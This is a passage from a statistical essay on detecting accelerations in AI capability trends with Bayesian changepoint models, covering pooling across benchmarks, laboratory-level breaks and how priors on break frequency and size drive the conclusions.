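The last two lines make the model hierarchical by drawing each series' growth rate and change of growth rate from group distributions. B and m are the group means, and ω and τ measure how much the series differ. The analyst gives these four quantities priors and estimates them along with the other parameters. The starting levels aⱼ usually stay separate, because a low score on a hard benchmark is weak evidence of the level on an easy one. The growth rates must be in comparable units, such as doublings of the time horizon per year.

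### Shrinkage

Suppose an analyst has eight benchmarks and estimates a change of growth rate for each, in index points a year. The estimates average +4, each with a standard error of 6, and one of them is +10. With no pooling, the analyst takes the +10 at face value. Complete pooling assumes that all eight benchmarks changed by the same amount, so the best estimate for this one is +4. Partial pooling lands in between:

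pooled estimate = m + τ² / (τ² + s²) × (own estimate − m)

If the group spread τ is 3 and the standard error s is 6, the weight on the benchmark's own estimate is 9/45, or 0.2, and the result is 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2.

| Method | Estimated change | Standard error | Probability that growth rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 10 | 6.0 | 0.95 |
| Partial pooling, spread of 3 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 0.94 |
| Complete pooling | 4 | 2.1 | 0.97 |

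The estimate moves so far because a true change of 10 would be two standard deviations above the group mean, whereas an upward error of 6 is only one standard error. If the standard error were 2, the estimate would move only from 10 to 8.2. With the standard error of 6, pooling almost halves the estimated change but barely affects the probability that there was an increase.

The group spread also determines what the eight benchmarks imply about untested abilities. With a spread of 3, the probability that the group mean is positive is 0.95, but the probability that growth rose on a ninth benchmark from the same group is only 0.85, because that benchmark could differ from the mean. The second probability is more relevant to AI progress in general.

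### Why the spread needs a prior

So far the spread was given, but in practice the analyst has to estimate it from the scatter among the eight estimates, and most of that scatter is noise. A common method subtracts the expected noise from the observed variance. If the true spread is 3, this method estimates the spread as zero about 41 percent of the time. The software would then pool completely and estimate the same change for every benchmark.

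Suppose the eight estimates have a standard deviation of 6, which is what we would expect on average if there were no true differences. The data are then only 1.1 times as probable with a true spread of 0 as with a spread of 3, and twice as probable as with a spread of 6. Yet the pooled estimate for the benchmark that showed +10 is 4.0, 5.2 or 7.0 for spreads of 0, 3 and 6 respectively.

An informative prior helps here. A half-normal prior (the positive half of a normal distribution) with a scale of 3 puts 68 percent of its probability on spreads below 3 and 95 percent on spreads below 6. That seems reasonable for benchmarks that test the same AI models. A spread of 10 around a mean of 4 would imply that progress slowed sharply on many benchmarks and more than doubled on others.

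With only two series, a flat prior over all positive spreads fails because the resulting posterior does not integrate to one. With three, the prior works but leaves a lot of probability on implausibly large spreads, so there is very little pooling. This matters in practice when the groups are laboratories, since only a few compete at the frontier.

### Shared or separate break dates

The analyst must also decide whether all the series break on the same date. If they do, every series provides evidence about that date, so the analyst multiplies the Bayes factors across series at each candidate date and then averages over dates. If each series has its own date, the analyst averages over dates within each series first and then multiplies the results.

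The five candidate dates in the earlier example had Bayes factors of 0.8, 1.5, 3.8, 2.0 and 0.9, which average 1.8. Suppose a second benchmark has the same five factors and independent errors. The combined Bayes factor is 3.2 with separate dates and 4.4 with a shared date. Given a shared break, the probability of the third date rises from 42 to 65 percent with the second benchmark included. If the second benchmark's factors were instead 3.8, 2.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.5, with the peak at the first date, the combined Bayes factor would be 2.5 with a shared date and still 3.2 with separate dates. Neither comparison is close to decisive, so two noisy series can't show whether they broke together.

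Wrongly assuming a shared break date can hide real breaks. If growth on eight benchmarks doubles from 5 to 10 points a year, at dates spread evenly over two years, their average growth rises in small steps and looks like smooth acceleration, even though every benchmark had a sharp kink. Estimating a separate date for each benchmark avoids this error but loses most of the benefit of pooling. A compromise is to draw the dates from a group distribution too, so that they cluster around a common date with a spread of perhaps a few months. Letting some series have no break is also sensible.

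### When eight benchmarks count as one and a half

Most of the apparent gain from pooling depends on the errors being independent. Take the eight benchmarks again, with a mean change of 4 and standard errors of 6, and assume that there are no true differences between them. With independent errors and a flat prior for the mean, the standard error of the mean is 6/√8 = 2.1 and the probability that the mean change is positive is 0.97. If every pair of errors has a correlation ρ, then

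variance of the mean = (s²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.6, the factor in the second bracket is 5.2. The standard error rises to 4.8 and the probability falls to 0.80. The eight benchmarks are equivalent to 8/5.2, or about 1.5, independent ones. A single benchmark with the same estimate would have given 0.75, so the other seven add very little. A hundred benchmarks would still give only about 0.80.

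Correlation also makes partial pooling less effective. In the earlier example with a spread of 3 and a correlation of 0.6, pooling moves the estimate from +10 to 6.3, with a standard error of 5.3, only slightly below the 6.0 without pooling.

Correlated errors are also hard to notice because they make the estimates agree. With a correlation of 0.6 and no true differences, the eight estimates would typically have a standard deviation of only 3.8, and a reader could easily mistake that agreement for confirmation. An analyst might be suspicious that 3.8 is much smaller than the standard error of 6, but independent errors would produce so little scatter about one time in ten.

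The most obvious cause of correlation is that the benchmarks test the same AI models. A release that is unusually strong for its date will score above the trend on most benchmarks, and if it comes late in the series, it will steepen all the slopes. If such shared deviations account for 60 percent of the error variance, the correlation is 0.6. The analyst can add a term for each AI model that applies to all its scores, which makes the standard error of the group mean more accurate.

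Shared training targets are hard to model. Developers train for programming and mathematics, so progress on several benchmarks in those fields may speed up together without a similar change elsewhere. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, WeirdML and a composite of mathematics benchmarks. It found acceleration in all but WeirdML. One possible reason is that recent reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, didn't target tasks like those in WeirdML. Treating the other three results as independent would overstate the evidence, since all three may result from what developers chose to train. The analyst could put heavily trained skills and neglected ones in separate groups, but would have to guess which skills belong in each.

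The choice of benchmarks can push every estimate upwards. Researchers tend to build and publish tests in areas where they expect progress soon, and evaluators stop running tests that show no progress. Adding more benchmarks chosen in the same way would narrow the interval around a biased average, and no term in the trend model corrects this bias. The analyst has to choose the benchmarks before looking at their trends, and include some on which models have barely improved.

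### METR's comparison across domains

The best real data for such a model come from a July 2025 comparison in which METR estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. The benchmarks cover software, competitive programming, mathematics contests, science questions, computer use, video and self-driving. Expressing progress as doublings of the time horizon gives the growth rates a common unit.

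| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | 2 to 6 |
| Computer use through a screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months | 0.6 |

METR concluded that the data were noisy for any one benchmark but showed a similar trend in aggregate, with no domain clearly growing more slowly than exponentially. This is informal pooling. A hierarchical model would also estimate how much growth rates differ after allowing for noise.

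Computer use shows why an analyst should pool the slopes but not the levels. A horizon 50 times shorter than software's is 5.6 doublings behind. At one doubling every four months, this is a lag of almost two years, which agrees with METR's figure. If growth speeds up when AI models pass some level of ability, the lag means computer use should break about two years after software. If it speeds up when laboratories adopt a new training method, both should break at about the same time.

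Partial pooling can distort the growth rate of a benchmark that doesn't belong in the group, such as one for self-driving. Suppose the group mean is 3.5 doublings a year, the standard deviation across benchmarks is 1, and each benchmark's growth rate has a standard error of 1.5. Partial pooling would move a benchmark from 6 doublings a year to 4.3, which is sensible. It would also move Tesla's software from 0.6 to 2.6, turning a doubling time of 20 months into one of less than five. The formula assumes that the analyst has no reason, before seeing the scores, to expect one member of the group to differ from the rest. This assumption fails for a car's driving system, which is a different technology with different training data. The analyst should leave it out or use a group distribution with thicker tails, which pulls outliers much less toward the mean.

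The benchmarks also differ in quality, so they shouldn't all get the same standard error. For the mock mathematics exam, METR had no human timings and assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed that success falls with task length at the average rate from its own suite. It checked this shortcut on four benchmarks. On its own software tasks, the resulting horizons were usually within 25 percent of the original ones. On the other three, the data with only overall scores gave faster growth than the more detailed data did. The reasons varied, and one was that some models from early 2024 were missing. Still, an analyst who assumes that the benchmarks' errors are independent would fail to allow for three errors in the same direction.

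METR also considered it plausible that benchmark builders choose domains where progress is likely in the months after publication. If so, all nine benchmarks could overstate the growth rate of AI abilities as a whole. The comparison is decent evidence that fast growth was not limited to METR's own tasks. It is weaker evidence of a change in the growth rate, because METR did not estimate a common break or test whether the benchmarks' growth rates changed at the same time.

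### Laboratories as groups

A hierarchical model can also treat each laboratory as a series. The industry frontier grows at roughly the rate of whichever laboratory leads at the time, so it can bend upwards when the lead changes, even if no laboratory speeds up. For example, if a laboratory improving by a steady 14 points a year overtakes one improving by a steady 7, the frontier's slope rises from 7 to 14 points a year on the day of the overtaking.

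The opposite can happen too, and nostalgebraist argued in November 2026, in the running LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that it did. The slope of the frontier ECI roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to nostalgebraist, this was an acceleration at OpenAI, which then overtook its rivals and became the frontier. Of the first five record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's list, four were OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025. Anthropic had been growing slightly faster than OpenAI before either break, so it was also faster after both, and it took the lead.

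The frontier can hide this. In an invented example, Laboratory O's score grows by 6 points a year, and that rate doubles after year 1. Laboratory A's score grows by 8 points a year, and its rate doubles after year 2.

| Year | Laboratory O | Laboratory A | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 126 | 128 | 128 |
| 1.5 | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| 2 | 138 | 136 | 138 |
| 2.5 | 144 | 144 | 144 |
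| 3 | 150 | 152 | 152 |

The frontier grows by 8 points a year until year 1.5, by 12 until year 2.5 and by 16 after that. Two doublings of the growth rate at the laboratories appear at the frontier as one doubling, split into two smaller steps, each half a year after the break that caused it. An analyst who had only the last column would get the number of doublings, their sizes and their dates wrong.

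In this pattern, each laboratory sped up once, by about the same factor, so the frontier didn't double its pace twice and end up four times as fast. To nostalgebraist, the simplest explanation was that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning gave both laboratories the same boost, and that it reached Anthropic a year later. The usual explanation instead attributes the 2024 break to reasoning models and the later one to AI agents that help with AI research.

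This argument is stronger as a description than as a causal explanation. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its supposed break, so the explanation holds only if the scale of the training mattered more than its adoption.

METR's assessment of Anthropic fits the descriptive half. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, but the increase falls to 1.4 times the previous pace when models from other laboratories are included. Similarly, laboratory A in the invented example doubles its rate while the frontier speeds up by only a third. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also offered other explanations, namely that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low or that its models may be less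 tuned to benchmarks than others.

Other commentators disagreed about whether Anthropic's break was a kink. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that the public models alone could be read as a single jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, but thought that scores for unreleased models ruled this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fit the data quite well. If that is right, Anthropic's growth rate rose by clearly less than a factor of two, and its break looks less like OpenAI's.

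Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, proposed a test of whether AI assistance had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. If it had, OpenAI should have seen a large gain too, because its models are not far behind Anthropic's. OpenAI's own figures showed a steep rise in its researchers' use of coding tools, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled out. This is some evidence against AI assistance as the main cause of a speed-up at Anthropic. However, experiments per researcher are a poor substitute for a capability trend, because better-chosen experiments could speed up progress even if their number stayed the same.

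### What a test would need

A model with laboratory-level breaks could compare these accounts directly, because they predict different patterns.

| Account | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Reasoning training reached laboratories at different times | One rise of similar size at each laboratory, on separate dates |
| AI assistance sped up research | Rises at about the same time wherever staff use comparable tools, including at laboratories that had already sped up once |
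| A faster laboratory overtook a slower one | A kink in the industry frontier but none at any laboratory |
| The index is stretched above some level | A rise at each laboratory when its models reach that level |

The data should include every model that beat its own laboratory's previous best, even if it set no industry record. Otherwise a laboratory has no data points while it is behind, which is when Anthropic's break supposedly began. All the scores must come from the same version of the same index. Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Claude Fable 5.2 has 174 points on the ECI but 179.4 on Anthropic's own version of it. Mixing the two would add a false gain of about five points.

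Unreleased models have no release date, and if the analyst dates them by when they were ready, the end of Anthropic's series will look steeper than a series of public releases would. Some may also be near-duplicates of public models. dprkay thought two of the unreleased models in METR's chart were versions of public models built on the same pretraining. If so, each shares most of its deviation from the trend with its public counterpart.

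The prior for the change should apply to the ratio of the new growth rate to the old one, since the laboratories started at different rates. Two laboratories are too few to estimate how much this ratio varies. Bot Mutiny gives METR's 95 percent interval for Anthropic's speed-up as 1.5 to 2.8. If OpenAI's is equally uncertain, one laboratory's true speed-up factor could be about 50 percent larger than the other's even if both estimates were exactly 2. The matching factors are therefore weak evidence for a common cause. Google DeepMind would be a useful third case, because its Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch AI's table at the end of 2025 and nostalgebraist's explanation implies that the laboratory should have had one similar break of its own.

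The stretched-scale account can already be partly tested. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, around the time of OpenAI's break. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, so at 8 points a year Anthropic would have passed 137 in about May 2025, several months before its own break. This is mild evidence against a stretched scale, though the dates of both breaks are uncertain.

The model should also allow a laboratory to break more than once. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined how well 13 OpenAI models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. They found that the error had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the preceding years. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) attributed this to causes specific to OpenAI, which had struggled to scale up pretraining for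 two years and then caught up all at once. The measure also isn't equivalent to the ECI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) pointed out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage to which nostalgebraist attributes the earlier breaks. But the faster decline could be an early sign of a second acceleration at OpenAI, which a model with only one break per laboratory would rule out.

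## How priors on break frequency and size drive the answer

An analyst with many series can estimate some of the priors from the data, but with one short series has to supply them. The two that matter most are the break rate, which sets the prior probability of a break, and the effect-size prior, which helps determine how much the data change that probability. The earlier example, in which the growth rate rose by an estimated 7 index points a year with a standard error of 3, shows how much the answer depends on each.

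### One estimate under nine priors

Suppose the series covers three years and the analyst knows when any break would have happened. The formula used for a gap between releases also converts the yearly break rate into a prior probability of a break in this window. The effect-size prior is normal and centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1, 5 or 50 points a year. The last three columns give the posterior probability of a break.

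| Average time between breaks | Prior probability of a break | Standard deviation 1 (Bayes factor 1.2) | Standard deviation 5 (Bayes factor 3.8) | Standard deviation 50 (Bayes factor 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 10 years | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 2 years | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

The probability rises down each column because the starting odds rise from about 1 to 10 in the first row to 3.5 to 1 in the last, while the Bayes factor is the same in every row.

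Across a row, the probability rises and then falls as the standard deviation increases. With a standard deviation of 1, the one-break model makes almost the same predictions as a straight line, so both fit the data about equally well and the posterior stays close to the prior. With 5, the model puts plenty of probability on changes near 7. With 50, it spreads its probability over much larger changes, so an estimate of 7 counts slightly against it. Over these ranges, varying the break rate changes the odds by a factor of 33, while varying the standard deviation changes them by a factor of only 4.

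The table overstates the evidence for a break because it assumes the break date is known, and analysts rarely know it. With the five candidate dates used earlier, the Bayes factor was 1.8, which would lower the middle entry from 0.57 to 0.39. The bottom row assumes one break every two years, which makes two or more breaks in three years (probability 0.44) more likely than exactly one (0.33). An analyst who believes that rate shouldn't use a one-break model.

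*Detecting Changes in the Transmission Rate of a Stochastic Epidemic Model* (2022) used simulations to compare three priors for the chance of a new break, with means of 50, 17 and 9 percent. They gave similar results when the changes were clear. When the changes were subtle, the prior with the lowest mean gave fewer false breaks and was better at finding the real ones. The AI record, with its few noisy points, looks more like the subtle case. *Detecting Multiple Random Changepoints in Bayesian Piecewise Growth Mixture Models* (2017) also used simulations, allowing up to five breaks and comparing priors with means of 1.25 and 3.75 breaks. The prior with the lower mean tended to give too few breaks and the other too many, though the true number was still the most probable in every scenario.

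### Why a very wide prior favours no break

Analysts often choose a wide prior because they don't want to prejudge the answer. In a test for a break, a wide enough prior does prejudge it. When the prior's standard deviation τ is much larger than the standard error s, the Bayes factor is approximately

Bayes factor ≈ (s / τ) × exp(z²/2)

where z is again the estimate divided by its standard error. The exponential is 15.2 in the example, so the Bayes factor is about 0.9 when τ is 50 and 0.09 when τ is 500. As *The Bayesian Way* (2025) points out, it goes to zero as the prior widens, whatever the data are. This is the Lindley–Bartlett paradox. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) traces it to a 1957 paper by Dennis Lindley and a correction that M. S. Bartlett published the same year. Lindley himself noted that Harold Jeffreys had already set out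 the facts in 1939, according to *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013).

It seems paradoxical because a conventional test of the same estimate gives a p-value of 0.02 and rejects steady growth. *Bayesian Hypothesis Testing* (2018) explains the conflict by considering results between 1.96 and 2.56 standard errors above zero, a range that includes this one. Under steady growth, the chance of such a result is 2.0 percent. If there was a break, the chance is 6.3 percent when break sizes have a standard deviation of 5. With a standard deviation of 50, which means breaks are usually enormous, it falls to 1.4 percent, lower than under steady growth.

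Lindley's own version keeps z fixed and adds data. A much longer record might give an estimated rise of 0.7 points a year with a standard error of 0.3. The p-value is still 0.02, but with a prior standard deviation of 5 the Bayes factor is 0.9. For a given z, the Bayes factor depends only on the ratio of τ to s, so cutting the standard error to a tenth has the same effect as making the prior ten times as wide.

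*Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025) argues that Bartlett's result is a paradox only for people who think a diffuse prior expresses a lack of knowledge. That seems right, because a prior standard deviation of 50 gives a 69 percent probability to a change of more than 20 points a year in either direction, which is a strong opinion about AI progress that probably nobody holds.

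### Allowing only increases

Someone looking for acceleration may decide that a break can only speed growth up. The analyst then drops the negative half of the effect-size prior and doubles the positive half. The new Bayes factor is the old one multiplied by the ratio of two probabilities of an increase, one after seeing the data and one before, both assuming a break:

3.8 × 0.98 / 0.5 = 7.4

It nearly doubles because the original prior spent half its probability on slowdowns, which predicted the data badly.

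Whether this makes acceleration more probable depends on the prior odds. Increases are a subset of breaks, so they should normally get less prior probability than breaks overall. If breaks come once in ten years and half of them are increases, the prior probability of an increase is 0.13 and the posterior is 0.56. The two-sided analysis gives the same figure (0.57 × 0.98). An analyst who assigns the whole 0.26 to increases gets a posterior of 0.72. That gain comes entirely from ruling out slowdowns in advance, which is hard to defend when a shortage of chips, money or training data could cause one.

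In the example, no prior on effect size can raise the Bayes factor for a break above 15.2. The Bayes factor averages the likelihood ratio over possible sizes of the change, and an average can't exceed its largest term, which here is exp(z²/2), for a rise of exactly 7. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) derives the same bound for a prior that treats every order of magnitude as equally likely. Symmetric priors centred on zero can't give more than 7.6, because they put as much probability on falls as on rises. Normal priors centred on zero give at most 4.0, with a standard deviation of 6.3, so the example's choice of 5 was almost the most favourable to a break among them.

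The ceiling limits how much disagreement about break size can change the answer. If breaks come less often than once every 47 years, no effect-size prior can make a break more likely than not on this evidence. For normal priors centred on zero, the threshold is about once every 13 years.

### Estimating the size of the change

The width of the prior matters much less when the analyst assumes that a break occurred and asks only how large it was.

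| Standard deviation of the prior | Bayes factor for a break | Estimated rise, given a break | Posterior standard deviation | Probability that growth rose, given a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 2.6 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 0.99 |

Between the last two rows, the Bayes factor falls by a factor of ten while the other columns hardly change. In a similar example from *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (Yao and Gelman, 2020), widening the prior for a regression slope from a standard deviation of 10 to 1,000 changes the Bayes factor about a hundredfold but has essentially no effect on the estimated slope. Yao and Gelman consider this dependence on features of the prior that barely affect the estimates to be the main problem with Bayes factors.

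A wide prior can still make estimates overconfident. Yao and Gelman note that with a flat prior, an estimate just one standard error above zero gives an 84 percent probability that the true effect is positive. Anyone who regularly offered 5-to-1 odds on evidence that weak would lose money. They suggest that a prior about as wide as the standard error is often more realistic. For an estimated rise of 3 points a year with a standard error of 3, that prior would lower the probability of an increase from 84 to 76 percent.

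*A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) uses the same idea to set defaults, and notes that it violates Bayes' rule as data come in. Analysing 100 people and then 300 more gives a different answer from analysing all 400 together, because the prior narrows as the standard error falls. In an AI series, each new release would reduce the assumed size of breaks, even though nobody had learned anything new about them. It is better to set the prior in points per year and keep it fixed as data arrive.

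### Choosing the two priors

The textbook chapter *Bayes factors* describes the marginal likelihood as the model's prior predictions evaluated on the observed data, so it makes sense to look at those predictions first. The analyst draws a starting level, a growth rate, a break date and a change of slope from the priors, adds noise, and plots the resulting series. After a few dozen plots, it is usually obvious whether the priors allow absurd histories or exclude plausible ones.

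If the index was growing by 10 points a year, a standard deviation of 50 means that the frontier declines after 42 percent of breaks and grows more than three times as fast after 34 percent. A standard deviation of 1 is too small rather than too large, since it almost never changes the growth rate by more than 3 points and so excludes the accelerations under debate. With a standard deviation of 5, growth more than doubles after 2 percent of breaks and turns negative after another 2 percent. Yao and Gelman connect this kind of check with the "device of imaginary results", which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1950.

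An analyst who thinks doublings are more common than that and declines are impossible can put the prior on the ratio of the new growth rate to the old. Suppose the logarithm of the ratio has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Growth then more than doubles after 8 percent of breaks and never turns negative. If the old rate was 10, the Bayes factor is 3.4, close to the original 3.8. A Cauchy prior with a scale of 5, which has much thicker tails than a normal prior, gives 2.9. Among priors that produce sensible series, the exact shape doesn't seem to matter much here.

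In *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, Vehtari (2026) warns that common plots can mislead when their hidden assumptions don't fit the data. For trends, the analyst should plot the simulated series separately instead of averaging them. Upward and downward kinks cancel in the average, so it looks straight even when half the series have a large break.

The break rate is harder to check by eye, because a plot of one three-year window shows only whether a break occurred. Adams and MacKay write a constant break rate as one divided by the average time between breaks, and most people will find that time easier to argue about. It should come from a stated reference class, a set of comparable trends in which somebody has counted the breaks. If an analyst follows ten technologies for 20 years each and finds eight breaks, the average is one every 25 years. The prior probability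 of a break in a three-year window is then 0.11, and the posterior in the example is 0.33. If a colleague counts only young, fast-growing technologies and finds four breaks in 20 years, or one every five years, the prior is 0.45 and the posterior is 0.76. Both classes are reasonable, and there may be no way to settle which one AI belongs to.

The reference class can't include the suspected break, or the analyst will count it twice, once in the prior and again in the data. The priors on frequency and size also have to describe the same set of breaks. An analyst who counts only large, famous breaks will get a low rate, and must then use a size prior that excludes small changes.

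Default priors are no substitute for this work, because they are set without reference to AI and can differ widely. *Bayesian detection of piecewise linear trends in replicated time-series* (2017) makes the probability of a given number of breaks inversely proportional to the number of ways of placing them. For 18 frontier points and at most three breaks, that gives a 7 percent prior probability of at least one break. The default settings of the *bcp* package give 73 percent for a series of the same length.

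### Expressing a prior as data

*Dangers of Bayesian analyses and how to address them* (Oke, September 2026) advises analysts to translate each prior into data that would carry the same information, then examine the source of these imaginary data as critically as they would a real study. The US Food and Drug Administration's support for Bayesian clinical trials prompted the review.

In the example, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 5 is equivalent to an earlier series that showed no change of slope, with a standard error of 5. To weigh the prior against the real series, the analyst divides the real series' squared standard error by the prior's variance, which gives 9/25, or 0.36. If the real series has ten frontier points, the prior is equivalent to about 3.6 more points, and a prior with a standard deviation of 1 is equivalent to 90 more. Nobody has 90 frontier points showing that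 growth rates hardly ever change, so an analyst who wants that prior has to explain where the knowledge came from. Greenland's *Comment* (2010) makes the same criticism of strong priors in medicine, which can amount to claiming data that don't exist.

This translation works well for estimation but can mislead in a test. A prior standard deviation of 50 looks harmless because it carries less weight than a twentieth of a frontier point, but it cuts the Bayes factor from 3.8 to 0.9. The analyst also needs the simulated series, which immediately show what is wrong with this prior.

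A prior on the break rate can also be expressed as an equivalent amount of data. One break in ten years and ten breaks in a century imply the same average rate, but the second is much stronger evidence for it. A gamma distribution, a standard prior for rates, can represent either. A gamma prior equivalent to one break in ten years has a 90 percent interval from one break in about 200 years to one in about three years.

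### What to report

Oke recommends that analysts also report a reference analysis without informative priors. In the example, this is the estimated rise of 7 points a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1 to 13. Readers can compare this with the Bayesian result, although it doesn't include a probability of a break.

Analysts should report the Bayes factor separately from the posterior, so that readers can apply their own prior odds. They can show the range of answers with a grid like the one above, provided it covers a wide enough range of priors. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), a study of deliberation among AI models, recomputed each Bayes factor at three prior widths, the largest twice the smallest. In the slope example, a twofold increase in the prior standard deviation, from 3.5 to 7, would only move the Bayes factor from 3.1 to 3.9 and would not show that it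 can fall below 1.

It also helps to report the prior at which the conclusion changes. *A Subjective Bayesian Approach to Address Unchecked Assumptions in a Causal Analysis* (2026) reports the smallest prior weight a reader must put on a set of assumptions for a causal conclusion to hold. For two of its models these weights were 0.95 and 0.93, so only a reader who was already nearly certain of the assumptions should accept the conclusion.

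In the slope example, with a prior standard deviation of 5, a break is more likely than not if the assumed rate is higher than about one break in 13 years. The threshold is about one in 5 years with a standard deviation of 1, and about one in 4 years with a standard deviation of 50. If the rate is fixed at one break in ten years, any standard deviation from about 3 to 14 gives a probability above one half. Readers who disagree with the analyst's priors can compare their own with these thresholds.

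Bayes factors can also vary strongly with noise in the data, as *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) warns. The Bayes factor would have been 1.0 if the estimated rise had been one standard error lower, at 4, and 31 if it had been one standard error higher, which is a wider range than the effect-size priors produced.

Regulators already ask for much of this in medicine. According to *bayprior* (2026), which introduces software for documenting priors, the Food and Drug Administration asks companies in its 2026 draft guidance to justify a prior in detail, quantify its influence, and test how the analysis performs when the prior conflicts with the data.

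### Is an answer that depends on the prior worth having?

A sceptic could conclude from a grid that runs from 0.09 to 0.93 that the analyst has learned nothing, and several criticisms support this. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) objects to "spiked" priors, which put a lump of probability on exactly no effect, because the resulting support for no effect may come mostly from the prior. *Vitamin E, Mortality, and the Bayesian Gloss* describes how the statistician Sander Greenland made this objection to a meta-analysis of 22 trials, which had concluded that vitamin E was unlikely to affect mortality at any dose. Greenland argued that the spikes had inflated this conclusion and had no basis, since some dose must be toxic. The no-break model is the same kind of spike, and its prior probability is 90 percent in the first row of the grid.

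Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objects that a default Bayesian test compares "no effect" with an alternative chosen for mathematical convenience, so it can support "no effect" by rejecting something that no theory proposed. This objection fits the last column of the grid well, but it is weaker for the middle column, where the alternative at least resembles what people mean by an acceleration.

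Critics of priors can also point to methods that don't need them. *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors* (2026) notes that a frequentist can start without an unfounded probability distribution and add subjective information later as a penalty in the likelihood. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that the designers of a tool for small AI evaluations chose a mostly frequentist approach partly because users find priors hard to set.

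Defenders reply that users of the other methods make the same choices without stating them. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* argues that analysts who call their method objective make it hard to recognise what they have assumed. Suppose many analysts each test a three-year series for a break at the 5 percent significance level, and the sizes of real breaks follow the prior with a standard deviation of 5. The test detects 31 percent of the real breaks. If breaks come once in 30 years, 60 percent of the significant results are false alarms. That share falls to 31 percent if breaks come once in ten years, and to 4 percent if they come once in two years. An analyst who announces a break because p is below 0.05 therefore depends on the break rate as much as a Bayesian does, but never has to write it down. Someone who extends the latest trend line into the future also makes an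 assumption about the break rate, which is that it is zero.

This reply is convincing about the break rate, but less so about effect sizes. No method can turn a surprising slope into a probability of a break without assuming how often breaks occur. However, an analyst who reports only the estimated change and its interval doesn't have to specify how large breaks usually are, and gives up only the claim about whether a break occurred.

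Much then depends on whether "did a break occur?" is a sensible question. Yao and Gelman accept Bayes factors when the alternatives are truly discrete, such as whether someone was at the scene of a crime. If growth changes only when laboratories adopt a new way of training, a break is a real event and its probability is meaningful. If growth drifts a little all the time, there is no separate event to detect, and it is better to report the probability that growth rose by more than some stated amount. Experts are unlikely to settle the general dispute soon. In *Discussion points for Bayesian inference*, Aczel, Hoekstra and colleagues, a group of twelve that included both critics and defenders of Bayes factors, began by observing that there is no agreed way to conduct a Bayesian analysis.

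### What more frontier points can settle

More data reduce the influence of the effect-size prior. The table assumes that the estimated rise stays at 7 points a year, that breaks occur once every ten years, and that the standard error falls with the square root of the number of data points in the same three years.

| Frontier points | Standard error | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 5 | Standard deviation 50 |
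|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| 23 | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 0.89 | > 0.99 | > 0.99 |

The Bayes factor for a standard deviation of 5 stays about four times as large as the one for 50, however many points are in the data. But with 40 points they are about 6,300 and 1,600, both large enough that the difference no longer matters.

Agreement takes much longer if growth never changed. If the estimated change is exactly zero, going from 10 points to 40 lowers the probability of a break only from 0.15 to 0.09 when the standard deviation is 5, and from 0.25 to 0.23 when it is 1. A steady trend and a trend with a tiny break predict nearly the same scores, so data can rule out a large break far more easily than a small one.

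Extra data points also can't fix a bad model of the data. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) notes that the prior's influence decreases with sample size and that a misspecified model is the bigger problem. If an index is stretched near the top, forty frontier points would put the posterior probability near 1 for a break that never happened.

Extra models released within the same three years add no evidence about the break rate, because that evidence comes from breaks. Even an analyst who could date every break perfectly would need more than 20 of them to narrow the 90 percent interval for the rate until its upper end was twice its lower end. At one break every ten years, observing that many would take over two centuries. Pooling data across laboratories or benchmarks helps only if their breaks are independent, which shared training methods make unlikely.

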